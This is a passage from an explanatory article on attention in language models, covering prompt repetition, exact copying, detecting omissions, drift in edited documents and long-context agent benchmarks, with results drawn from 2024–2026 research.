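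Widjaja and colleagues also tried deleting the first copy's entries from the cache once the second copy was in place. The average score fell to 64.4, below the score for a single prompt, though it should have changed little if the second copy were just a better encoding of the same text. Scores on two medical and general-knowledge tests hardly changed from full repetition, but accuracy on school maths problems fell from 87.3 to 76.6 per cent. Part of the drop may have come from deleting the very first token, where attention heads tend to put spare weight, but the second copy still seems to work best alongside the first.

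Which part of a prompt is repeated matters as much as the amount of repetition. Leviathan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sagi Shaier in which repeating only the question brought no gain. This fits the encoding argument, because a question at the end of a prompt can already draw on everything before it. The "question" that Xu and colleagues repeated was the whole problem, including its facts.

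Repeating only the instructions has yet another effect. Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, asked seven models, including Llama 4 Scout and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, to work through 300 medical questions in eight prescribed steps. With a second copy of the instructions, the share of answers that passed a software check on all eight steps rose from 90.22 to 93.17 per cent. The share of correct diagnoses stayed at 60.21 per cent, and the models committed to a conclusion before the proper step slightly more often. A reader who compared 30 pairs of answers that the software had scored as improved saw no difference in 20.

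### Rival explanations

The softmax arithmetic counts against the idea that repeating the full prompt helps by giving it more weight. In the earlier example, one good match among 100,000 poor ones got 0.4 per cent of the attention. If the prompt appears twice and the second copy's keys are the same as the first's, two good matches among 200,000 poor ones still get 0.4 per cent between them. The prompt gains weight only relative to whatever lies outside it. The right entry's share can rise only if the second copy's vectors differ from the first's, or if the queries differ.

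Unlike repeating the whole prompt, selective repetition copies only some tokens and introduces them with an instruction to attend to them. Its gains could come from the extra weight on those tokens, from encoding them again, or from both.

*When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that more attention means better recall. Wang repeated a single noun up to 30 times and measured its probability as the next word. Directly after the repetitions, the probability rose and levelled off, but after a new opening such as *The word I keep thinking about is*, it rose and then fell. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability after a new opening peaked at 12.5 per cent with five copies and fell to 6.2 per cent with 30, while the share of attention going to the repeated words rose from about 11 per cent at three copies to 47 per cent at 30.

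Wang reports the decline in all 13 models tested, but the measure compares each word's highest probability with its probability at 30 copies, so it can never be negative. The average curves are stronger evidence, and they turned down in 12 of the 13 models. The test used single-token nouns, and repeating a noun 30 times is very different from including a contract twice. In most of the models the peak came at three copies or more, so the result is a reason for caution about heavy repetition but little evidence against sending a prompt twice.

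A more serious rival explanation is that extra text gives the network more positions to compute in. According to a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, each token after the question can attend to the problem and do part of the calculation in its own hidden states. The answer position then reads the results through the keys and values stored there. The same tokens would be useless at the start of the prompt, because there would be nothing yet to compute on.

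Meaningless filler text didn't help older models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on common benchmarks, and the full stops that Leviathan and colleagues added didn't help either. Some newer models do benefit. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition maths problems without writing any reasoning, counting between the problem and the answer raised its score from 45 to 51 per cent. Repeating the problem also helped. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 do such hidden work in the cache. Transplanting the stored entries at the filler positions from one example into another swapped the answers.

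For models like these, some of the gain from repeating the prompt probably comes from the extra positions, and any text of the same length would have produced it. The extra positions are less likely to explain the jump from 21 to 97 per cent on the list of names, because padding of the same length did nothing in that experiment. Both explanations depend on the fact that the useful computation has to happen at positions after the question.

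### Why reasoning models restate the prompt

Models that write out their reasoning often begin by restating the problem without being asked. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) lists problem restatement as one category of sentence in such reasoning. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found restatements in 71 to 86 per cent of the solutions that three open reasoning models wrote for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

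Restating the problem may help because the restated words get a new encoding at positions after the question, as happens when a model copies out a clause while reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards solutions that reach the right answer, so if restating the problem makes right answers more common, training will strengthen the habit even though no one designed it. Hao and colleagues consider the origin of the behaviour not fully understood.

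Researchers tested whether prompting a model to look back at the question helps. They cut failed solutions off halfway and let the model continue, either directly or after the inserted words "now I need to look back at the question again:". The insertion raised the share of correct answers from 15.9 to 26.2 per cent for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, and from 21.3 to 29.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The version of Qwen3-8B without reasoning training did not improve. They did not test a neutral phrase of similar length, so some of the gain may come from any prompt to stop and reconsider.

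Attention in the Llama model was consistent with this. In the middle layers, the tokens of correct solutions gave 14.5 per cent of their attention to the opening restatement, compared with 11.6 per cent in wrong ones. Attention to the original question hardly differed, at 12.2 and 11.5 per cent. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the model relies on its own restatement at least as much as on the user's words. If so, an error in the restatement would matter more than a slip in a person's notes, since a person would normally check the original.

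Hao and colleagues also trained models on the same worked solutions with and without an opening restatement. Qwen3-8B scored 93.1 per cent on GSM8K with the restatement and 90.3 without it. The Llama model did slightly worse with it under strict marking, scoring 78.2 against 80.5.

Reasoning models restate more of their input as the document gets longer. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, gave seven reasoning models arithmetic problems scattered through 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of irrelevant numerical text. They measured the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also occurred in the prompt. For Claude Opus 4.5, which copied least, the share rose from 20.0 per cent at 8,000 tokens to 29.7 per cent at 64,000. For Qwen3.5-Plus, it rose from 41.5 to 70.8 per cent.

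DeepSeek-V3.2 was less accurate when its reasoning copied heavily from the prompt. At 64,000 tokens, it got 55 to 64 per cent right as long as fewer than 40 per cent of the ten-token sequences in its reasoning were copied from the prompt. Above that, accuracy fell to 11 per cent and then to zero, while the reasoning grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. The pattern held among problems that needed the same number of steps, but copying may not be the cause, since a model that is already failing to solve a problem may copy more.

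Correct solutions also copied more of the sentences the problem depended on and fewer of the others. This would be expected if restating works by giving chosen words a new encoding, because copying everything leaves later queries with as many competing entries as before. Fang and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models with a reward for copying relevant sentences and a penalty for copying irrelevant ones. Average scores on five other benchmarks were up to 4.6 points higher than with training that rewarded only correct answers, and the models copied less and wrote shorter reasoning.

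## Tests of exact copying and of noticing what is missing

Restating a problem helps a model only if the restatement is accurate. Quoting a clause or moving figures into a table also requires accurate copying, since one wrong character can spoil the result. A person can copy even a monotonous string from an open page by keeping a finger on the place, but a model has to find the right stored entry at every step. Copying therefore directly tests a model's lookups.

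### Strings that repeat themselves

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues gave two copying tasks to five leading models of June 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus) and counted only exact copies as correct. In the first task, the model had to repeat a string of 128 to 4,095 symbols that used only two different symbols. In the second, it had to turn a comma-separated series of 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list. The measurements came from simulated experiments, such as a swinging pendulum, and the series repeated every 2 to 10 values.

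All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings, although every string fitted easily in their context windows. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50 per cent. However, a string counted as correct only if every symbol was right, which makes small error rates look large. A model that made one random error in every 2,900 symbols would copy a 2,000-symbol string perfectly only half the time. Gemini ran with little reasoning, and DeepSeek and Qwen with none, so for these models the test measured mostly direct copying.

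The errors were systematic. Wen and colleagues took a block of 4 to 10 letters, repeated it until the string had 1,000 letters, and then changed between 2 and 30 per cent of the letters at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen copied the strings less accurately when more of the blocks were left intact, even though those strings were easier to describe.

Length alone harms copying much less than repetition does. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly, but on long runs of one letter they often wrote too many or too few. Asked to copy 300 *b*s, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters in one trial, probably stopping only because it reached the limit of 20,000 tokens per answer. It returned nothing in 69 of 250 trials with a single repeated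 letter, but never did so with random letters.

The tokenizer makes such strings even more uniform. OpenAI's tokenizer turns 300 *b*s into 75 copies of the token *bbbb*, and 302 *b*s into the same 75 copies followed by *bb*. The model therefore receives the run's length mainly as a number of identical tokens, which it has to work out to know when to stop.

### Why similar passages confuse the lookup

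An induction head copies by finding an earlier match for the latest tokens and returning the token that followed it. This is dependable on random text. In a string of 1,000 random lowercase letters, the chance that any six-letter sequence occurs twice is about 1 in 600, so a six-letter match is almost always the right one.

Some of the strings in the test by Wen and colleagues come from a process that writes a string twice with a random symbol between the copies, then does the same to the result. Three rounds can give

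0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0

Suppose a model has copied the first three symbols, *010*, and searches the source for them. They occur five times, followed in order by 0, 1, 1, 0 and the end of the string. A longer match doesn't always help. Once the model has copied seven symbols, *0100010*, they match both the beginning and the end of the source. A 1 follows the first match, and the string ends after the second. If the two keys score equally, the head returns an even blend of both.

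The alternative is to copy by place, fetching symbol *k* of the source to write symbol *k* of the copy. This always works, but how far back the head must reach depends on the string's length. In a prompt with three marker tokens between the source and the copy, the right entry is 17 positions back for a 15-symbol string and 1,002 back for a 1,000-symbol string. Rotary encoding makes it easy to reach back a fixed distance, such as one token, and much harder to reach back one that changes with every prompt.

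Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer can copy every string of 0s and 1s up to five symbols long if its position scheme depends only on the distance between two tokens, as rotary encoding does. Two layers with rotary encoding are enough in principle, because the first can compute each position's distance from the markers and the second can match those distances. The architecture of current models therefore allows copying by position, but training does not reliably produce it.

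The researchers trained a two-layer model on strings of up to 100 symbols to see what it would learn, then looked at its attention on a string it copied wrongly. Some attention in the first layer went to the markers around the string, as copying by place would require, and some followed the pattern of an induction head. The head in the second layer attended to the right symbol and also, at regular intervals, to similar places nearby. The model seems to have learned a mixture of copying by place and copying by matching. The part based on place failed on strings longer than those in training, and the part based on matching failed on repetition.

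### A run too long to measure

When a model copies a run of one letter, the only difficulty is stopping. To continue the copy, the model needs only another *b*, but to end it correctly it has to distinguish 300 *b*s from 299. Rotary encoding helps little because it changes only the attention weights. A head in the first layer gets the same result however it divides its attention among the *b*s, as with the prompt that repeats only *the*, so the length of the run can affect that result only through the share of attention that goes to other tokens, such as the marker at the start. If every token scores the same, the marker's share is 1/300 after 299 *b*s and 1/301 after 300.

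Rounding can erase even this difference. To compute its weights, a head adds up one term per token. Suppose each term is 1 and the computer adds them one at a time in bfloat16. That format represents every whole number up to 256 exactly, but just above 256 it can represent only even ones. Once the sum reaches 256, adding 1 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so the sum stops growing. Runs of 257 and 5,000 tokens therefore both give a total of 256.

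Guo and colleagues turn this into a theorem. It concerns transformers in which position enters only as a number added to each attention score, and in which that number stops changing beyond some distance. It also assumes that the computer adds the terms from left to right and rounds after each step. If n_ℓ is the distance beyond which the added number is constant in layer ℓ, and the number format has *p* bits, then after a run of

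κ = Σ_ℓ (n_ℓ + 2ᵖ)

identical tokens, one more leaves the scores for the next token exactly the same. Suppose the source is longer than this and the model has copied it correctly up to the last *b*. Its scores haven't changed since the step before, so it writes another *b*, and continues until the context window is full. Otherwise it must have made a mistake earlier. Making the vectors longer does not help, because their length does not appear in the formula.

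The proof covers three position schemes:

- no position information at all except the causal mask
- a version of ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance, if the software computes each penalty by adding to the previous one and rounding
- Hard-ALiBi, in which some heads can attend only to the last few tokens, if those windows are short

It doesn't cover rotary encoding, so it doesn't explain why Qwen3.5 wrote nearly 80,000 *b*s. It also doesn't cover ALiBi when each penalty is computed directly, or the original transformer's sinusoidal encoding, which adds a position vector to every embedding.

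The bound is also loose at ordinary precision. For a 32-layer model without position information, the formula gives 8,192 tokens with 8-bit numbers but about 2.1 million with 16-bit numbers. A real model may lose count much earlier, as the sum that sticks at 256 suggests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the argument holds for other ways of adding. With exact addition, the share of attention would keep shrinking with every *b*.

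### Storing the place with the token

Guo and colleagues also prove that two layers can copy any string up to a chosen length and stop at the right point. Their design rotates values as well. Each head turns each value backwards by an angle proportional to its position, mixes the values as usual, and turns the result forwards by an angle proportional to the query's position. If the head attends only to a marker, the result has turned by an angle proportional to the distance from that marker. An angle that repeats every 5 tokens gives the distance only up to multiples of 5, so the design uses several heads with different prime periods. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders together determine every distance below the product of the periods.

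With periods 5, 7, 11 and 13, the product is 5,005. A distance of 1,000 leaves the remainders 0, 6, 10 and 12, and 1,001 leaves 1, 0, 0 and 0. Copying then takes two steps:

1. The first layer gives each source token its distance from the start marker, and each position in the copy its distance from the marker where the copy begins.
2. After 1,000 copied letters, a head in the second layer turns each of the four hands on by one step and looks for the source position with remainders 1, 0, 0 and 0. It finds the 1,001st letter or, if the source has only 1,000, the end marker.

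The search doesn't use the letters, so repetition can't make it match the wrong position. The vector size and numerical precision need to grow only very slowly with the maximum length.

The researchers trained small models on strings of up to 2,000 letters. The table gives the percentage of strings near that length that the models copied exactly, averaged over three training runs. The models with standard schemes had six layers, and those with rotated values had two.

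| Position scheme | Random letters | Runs of about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Rotary | 97.2 | 80.9 | 25.7 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 92.7 | 12.2 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Sinusoidal | 96.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Rotated values | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The model with rotated values averaged at least 98 per cent accuracy on lengths from 2,008 to 5,000, none of which it had seen in training. At 5,008 letters, its accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35 per cent. Beyond 5,005 letters, different places can have the same remainders, so a failure just past that length is good evidence that the model had learned to copy by place. With the same four periods applied to queries and keys instead, the model made no exact copies at 2,000 letters. On strings of one repeated letter, it predicted every letter correctly but never stopped at the right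 place.

These results somewhat overstate how well all the models copy, because the test gave them the correct copy up to each prediction, so one mistake couldn't cause others. The models were also trained only to copy, so it is still unknown how rotated values would affect a general language model.

Wen and colleagues also make position easier to look up, but they change the attention scores instead of the values. They give each token a row and a column, starting a new row after every line break, and rotate half of each query and key according to the row and the other half according to the column. If the source is on one line and the copy on the next, each symbol's original is in the row above at a fixed column distance, whatever the length of the string. With this encoding, a one-layer model trained on strings of up to 100 symbols copied strings more than 1,000 times as long without error.

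They also trained ordinary language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, then trained them further on copying strings with uneven mixtures of two symbols. The table shows the percentage of strings that the largest model copied exactly.

| Length | Rotary encoding | Rows and columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 2K | 26.8 | 100.0 |
| 4K | 0.0 | 92.0 |
| 8K | 0.0 | 61.8 |

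The two versions scored about the same on common-sense questions (45.9 and 46.8 per cent). Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain on copying, because Qwen3-8B, which uses rotary encoding, still failed after the same training. For the recursively built strings, the paper's main table and its appendix give different scores for the same model at 8K (87.3 and 1.8 per cent), so the size of that advantage is unclear.

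Rows and columns are the closest thing here to a reader's sense of where something is on a page, but they depend on the layout. When Wen and colleagues replaced the line break with another character, the advantage largely disappeared, though a variant that learns its own coordinates recovered it on short tests. Quoting a sentence from the middle of a paragraph would probably be harder too, because the column distance then depends on where the sentence begins. The design with rotated values needs a marker at the start of the source, and a clause in a forty-page lease has none. Both designs therefore need something else to find the beginning of the passage.

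### Contracts, articles, code and tables of figures

Ordinary documents repeat themselves less than these strings, but the model must find where the passage to copy begins and ends. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with four tasks in *When Copying Is Hard*. The model had to extract clauses from contracts into a structured format, find supporting statements in medical research articles, explain a piece of Python code and then reproduce it, or copy random sequences that resemble encryption keys. A single wrong character counted as failure. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for Qwen3-8B.

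| Version of the model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.3 | 77.2 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| With copying software | 34.8 | 86.2 | 96.5 | 90.4 |
| After extra training on the tasks | 96.5 | 94.5 | 97.8 | 90.0 |

Larger models do better but still make many errors. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of three larger models in the test, got 56.0 per cent of the contract tasks right.

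Extra training raised the score on contracts from 16.3 to 96.5 per cent. The original model almost certainly had the clauses' wording, since a modest adjustment to its weights was enough to make it reproduce them. More likely, it had not learned to choose the right clauses, end them in the right place and format them as the task required. The errors Zhang and colleagues describe fit this explanation. Some answers continued past the end of the passage, and one, a laboratory procedure from an article, stopped after its first sentence.

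Other errors occurred in the middle of a copy. In one key, Qwen3-8B wrote *Ipv* instead of *IPv* but copied every neighbouring token correctly. The right token had scored only slightly lower than the wrong one. When the model copied correctly, the right token usually scored far above the alternatives, and errors clustered where the scores were nearly tied. As in the cases where probes recovered the right word despite a wrong answer, the correct information had reached the output stage.

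The copying software in the table uses this without changing the model's weights. It searches the document's tokens for the longest sequence that matches the end of the answer so far and proposes the tokens that follow. The model then scores the proposal, a small trained component adjusts close decisions, and the software accepts tokens up to the first one that fails. The software gives the model access to the text itself, which it lacks on its own, but the text alone isn't sufficient. A rule that only allowed continuations found in the source left the average over three models almost unchanged, at 51.6 per cent against 51.9, because it couldn't determine where the passage should start and stop.

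Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, tested exact copying by asking 11 open models to write Python code containing 100, 300 or 500 given decimals, each with 28 digits. With 100 numbers, 41 per cent of the runs included all of them, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b included every number in every run. With 300 or 500, none of 4,400 runs included all the numbers. At 500, gpt-oss-120b included 36 per cent of the numbers on average and 271 in its best run.

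Haque and colleagues attribute part of the decline to errors adding up over a long list. A model that copies each number correctly 99.9 per cent of the time gets 500 in a row right 61 per cent of the time, and one that is 99 per cent accurate does so less than 1 per cent of the time. But the drop was steeper than any fixed error rate would give, and in more than half of the runs with 500 numbers, the output contained none of them.

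That pattern is hard to interpret. Random digits are easy to copy by matching context, and larger models copy random strings of thousands of letters. The best runs all ended well short of 500, which Haque and colleagues note would be consistent with a cap on output length, though they couldn't confirm one. Software for running models locally often caps prompt length, which might explain the runs with no numbers at all. The experiment shows that such a pipeline can corrupt a table without an error message, but it is weak evidence about what the models can retrieve.

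### Finding what someone has removed

Copying requires the model to find an entry that exists, whereas *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it can identify what has been removed. Each model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and sets of code changes. The prompts averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a short conventional program could solve every task.

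The score was F1, which here combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of listed lines that were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning mode on, averaged 69.6 per cent. It scored 96.0 on number sequences, 72.7 on poems and 40.0 on code changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better overall, at 71.2, and GPT-4o scored 42.0. The scores are from 2025, and these models are well behind those of late 2026.

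For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted as many foreign lines into the documents as they had removed, and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored around 99.5 per cent on poems and at least 86.2 per cent on code changes. The same models were bad at finding omissions in documents of the same length with the same number of edits.

### Whether a gap is hard to find because it has no key

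Fu and colleagues propose that attention itself is the cause. Suppose a prompt contains a lease and then a second version without the clause about pets. Queries match stored keys, but the deleted clause has no tokens in the second version, so there is no key there to match. The head can't return an empty result either. The clause does have keys in the first version, but the causal mask prevents its vectors there from recording that a later text omits it.

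To test this, they put a marker that reads *missing line* wherever they had removed something, which gives each gap a key. The average scores, in per cent, rose for all three models:

| Model | Gaps unmarked | Gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 |

A row of ten underscores also helped, though less. The two kinds of marker raised scores by an average of 35.7 per cent, or about 16 percentage points.

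The result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. A marker gives the head a key, but it also shows how many lines are missing and where, which would help a person too. Even with markers, Claude scored only 64.9 per cent on code changes, so finding the gap was only part of the problem. The model then has to find the corresponding place in the original and copy the right line.

The comparison with inserted lines also has a flaw. The inserted lines came from a dataset of Harry Potter material, so they stand out in a poem or a piece of code. A model could find them without comparing the two versions, which it must do to find a missing line. Inserting lines from a similar poem would have been a fairer test.

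Scores fell clearly as poems got longer, but length explains very little of the difficulty with code changes, which were the hardest. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues attribute this to gaps that are scattered instead of bunched together, but part of the drop comes from how F1 is calculated. A model that lists every line of the document gets an F1 of 18 per cent if a tenth of the lines are missing and 67 per cent if half are.

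A model could still notice a gap through attention. In the second lease, the clause after the gap can attend to the first lease, where a different clause precedes it, and the network could store a sign of the mismatch at that position, as it might for an incorrect invoice total. It would be more likely to do so if it already had the task when it encoded the second version. Removing the instruction from before the documents, leaving it only after them, lowered Claude's score on poems from 78.8 to 66.1. The other two models also did worse on poems and number sequences, but there was no clear effect on code changes. Putting a question before a passage mostly hurt performance in Ok and Lee's tests, but here the early instruction was added to a later one and told the model what kind of check to make.

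The reasoning modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved their scores by an average of only 7.9 per cent, while using about 8,000 extra tokens per task, more than the whole prompt contained. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were trying to reconstruct the document as they went. Such a reconstruction depends on copying, which was unreliable in the earlier tests.

### Omissions in clinical notes

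In practice, nobody marks the gaps, and often there is no earlier version to compare. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied notes that AI software writes from recordings of medical consultations. Companies often use a second model, called a judge, to check each note against the transcript. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 298 pairs, the flawed note omitted a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it added or altered one.

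The study tested eight versions of the judge, measuring how often each gave the flawed note a lower score than the correct version, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.50. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on additions and alterations but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. A judge from a second model family showed the same gap. Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and letting a program optimise the prompt changed how many notes the judges flagged, but didn't make them better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

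Fox and colleagues then had the judge model list the facts in the transcript and check separately whether each one was in the note. This replaces one open question about what is missing with many searches for particular facts. On single notes, with no twin to compare, a system built this way caught 24.6 per cent of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of complete notes. A single prompt that carried out the same steps caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent.

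Most omissions still went unnoticed when the model was given a list of the facts, which suggests that missing keys are not the whole explanation. The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement, and requiring a definite verdict on each fact accounted for the rest. Giving a query a target therefore helps, but a model also seems to need a separate decision for every item, because in a single overall judgement the weak signal from one missing fact can get lost among many others.

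Neither method could find an omission when the note mentioned the fact again elsewhere. For example, an examination finding may be missing from the examination section but still appear in the conclusions, where a search by content would find it. To notice the omission, the judge would have to check the right section, which again depends on place. Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in real notes appear more than once.

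Human reviewers may not share this asymmetry. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which doctors checked messages drafted by AI and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were omissions or false statements. The task and texts were different, so this at most suggests that having more trouble with omissions is specific to models.

### Omissions in lists of answers

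The difficulty also appears where the prompt contains no edited document. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models from 3 to 72 billion parameters a list of 15 words and a rule, such as *contains a double letter*. When the models judged one word at a time, their F1 scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.77 and rose with model size. When they had to write out all the words that fit, they scored from 0.26 to 0.48. Every word was in the prompt and had its own keys, so missing keys can't explain this gap. To write a list, the model must keep choosing items and decide when to stop, without separately checking each word it has left out.

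The same imbalance appears when models review a finished list. They detected planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions. With false alarms on correct lists subtracted, the detection rates were 30 per cent for extras and 9 per cent for omissions, and the rate for omissions was statistically compatible with zero. A reviewer can check each item on the list to find an extra, but has to think of a missing item before noticing that it was left out. This would be true of any reviewer, including one that doesn't use attention.

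Models wrote the answer keys for 43,227 test questions from a working service, and errors of omission outnumbered wrong inclusions ten to one. That count relied on model judges, so it is less certain than the controlled experiments.

Chen and colleagues found two ways to remove the gap between judging and listing when the prompt supplied a simple rule. Models scored about 0.99 when they wrote the rule as a short program instead of listing the words. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, its gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.01. Both methods replace one pass over the stored entries with a separate check of each item. They worked less well when models had to write tests for code from a prose description, with no rule to apply item by item. On that task, reasoning reduced Claude Opus's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 and did not help GPT-5.1.

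## Observations from long documents and agents at work

Editing a document combines several operations from the controlled tests. The model has to find the passages an instruction affects, change them and reproduce everything else exactly. People who delegate such work often don't check the result line by line. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much of a document survives a series of edits.

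### Twenty edits in a row

Edited documents are hard to mark because there is rarely one correct version. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by using edits that a second instruction can undo. One document is a non-profit's accounting ledger. The first instruction tells the model to split the ledger into separate files by expense type, and the second tells it to merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so a program can compare the two. Ten round trips make twenty interactions, each starting from the output of the one before.

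The program compares the documents' content rather than their exact text. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and weights them 40, 40 and 20 per cent. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't change the score, but writing 800 g lowers it. The test covers 52 kinds of document, including subtitles, sheet music and crystal structures. Each document has a few thousand tokens, and the prompt also contains 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the edit doesn't need.

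The table gives the percentage of content that survived with the three best of 19 models.

| Model | 2 interactions | 10 interactions | 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

Across all 19 models, about half the content was lost or wrong by the end. Python code was the exception, and 17 models preserved it almost perfectly. Newer models probably do better, since the score for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 per cent with GPT-4o to 71.5 per cent with GPT-5.4, released 16 months later.

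Each interaction is a separate session in which the software gives the model the documents as the previous session left them. The network encodes them from scratch, so the errors that build up are in the text, not in outdated cache entries. If the model writes a wrong amount in the third session, it receives that amount in the fourth as an ordinary part of the ledger, and no later session includes the original for comparison.

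About 80 per cent of the total loss came from single round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points, and half of Claude Opus 4.6's runs included at least one of these. Small, independent copying errors would have spread the loss evenly over the round trips, so this pattern suggests occasional wrong decisions more than a steady build-up of such errors. But a large drop in score need not mean a large error in the text, because one wrong quantity can take away many points.

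Splitting, merging and classifying were also harder than local changes to the wording, although the model had to write out the whole document either way. When an edit keeps the text in order, the model can copy most of it by continuing from the last match, as an induction head does. To merge five files by date, it has to repeatedly work out which entry comes next and find it. The extra errors could therefore come from working out the next entry or from finding it.

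Laban and colleagues also separated deletion from alteration. They counted structured elements, such as ingredients or ledger entries, before and after a round trip, then attributed any fall in the count to deletion and the rest of the loss to alteration. Weaker models' losses came mostly from deletion, while the strongest models' came mostly from alteration. The split is approximate, because a model that drops one entry and invents another leaves the count unchanged. Even so, the strongest models usually wrote something where an element belonged, so failing to find the element at all can't explain most of their errors. Those errors must come from retrieving its details, processing them or writing them down. A changed figure is also harder for a user to spot than a shorter ledger.

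Longer documents fared worse. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4 per cent of 1,000-token documents and 59.9 per cent of 10,000-token documents. Both lengths are far smaller than the context windows of current models, so the amount of text the model had to reproduce probably mattered more than the capacity of its stored state.

Removing the unneeded files raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8 per cent. This is the best evidence in the experiment of a lookup problem, because the document and instructions stayed the same and only the competing entries disappeared. It isn't conclusive, because any files that came before the document in the prompt also affected how the network encoded it.

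### A value that changed during a task

An agent is a model that uses software tools, for example to search a mailbox, query a database or write a file. The software adds each tool's output to the model's context. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests how well agents perform as this material grows. In one task, the agent must collect the dates of final exams from a course website and emails and enter them in a spreadsheet. The researchers kept the instructions the same and added more courses, announcements and emails. They measured the size of each environment as the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see everything relevant.

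The table shows, for three of the seven models, the percentage of tasks each one completed. Each size had 15 kinds of task, with five versions of each.

| Model | Context window | 8K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |

Part of the decline came from truncation rather than attention. When the context outgrew a model's window, the software cut off the oldest text, so the network had no entries for it. Truncation can't explain all of the decline, because Gemini 3 Flash had a window four times the size of the largest environment and still did much worse as the environments grew.

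One failure closely resembles the ones in the copying tests. The agent correctly identified machine M006's vibration reading at a certain time as 1.61, but later recorded the same reading as 2.46. Zeng and colleagues describe this as a type of error that long contexts make worse. Their example doesn't show how often it happens.

The first lookup clearly worked, so the network had encoded the reading well enough to retrieve it at least once. Every digit changed, which makes a slip on a single token unlikely. A table of sensor readings has many nearly identical rows, so an attention head could easily have attended to the row for another machine or time and retrieved that value instead. Alternatively, the model may have generated a plausible figure without retrieving one. Searching the tool's output for 2.46 would help distinguish these explanations. If the number appears in a neighbouring row,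 a lookup error is the more likely cause.

Other failures in the same experiment have causes that are easier to identify. An agent that had to find certain products in a shop's catalogue fetched the first 100, found none that qualified and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. The other products never entered its context, so neither encoding nor lookup could have lost them. Another agent, told to add results to a file without changing the column names, never opened the file and made up its own names. An attention head may have failed to retrieve the instruction, or the model may have retrieved it but not followed it.

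The agents also read a shrinking share of the material as the environment grew. Their number of tool calls rose with its size up to about 96,000 tokens, then levelled off. At the larger sizes they often hadn't read the relevant material, so the table doesn't measure how well the models recall what they have read.

### Recall at up to a million tokens

Tests that place all the text in the prompt measure recall more directly. Early results were poor. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models answered well when the relevant text was at the beginning or end of their context and badly when it was in the middle. In 2025 the software company Chroma popularised the term "context rot" for the way performance declines as the context gets longer.

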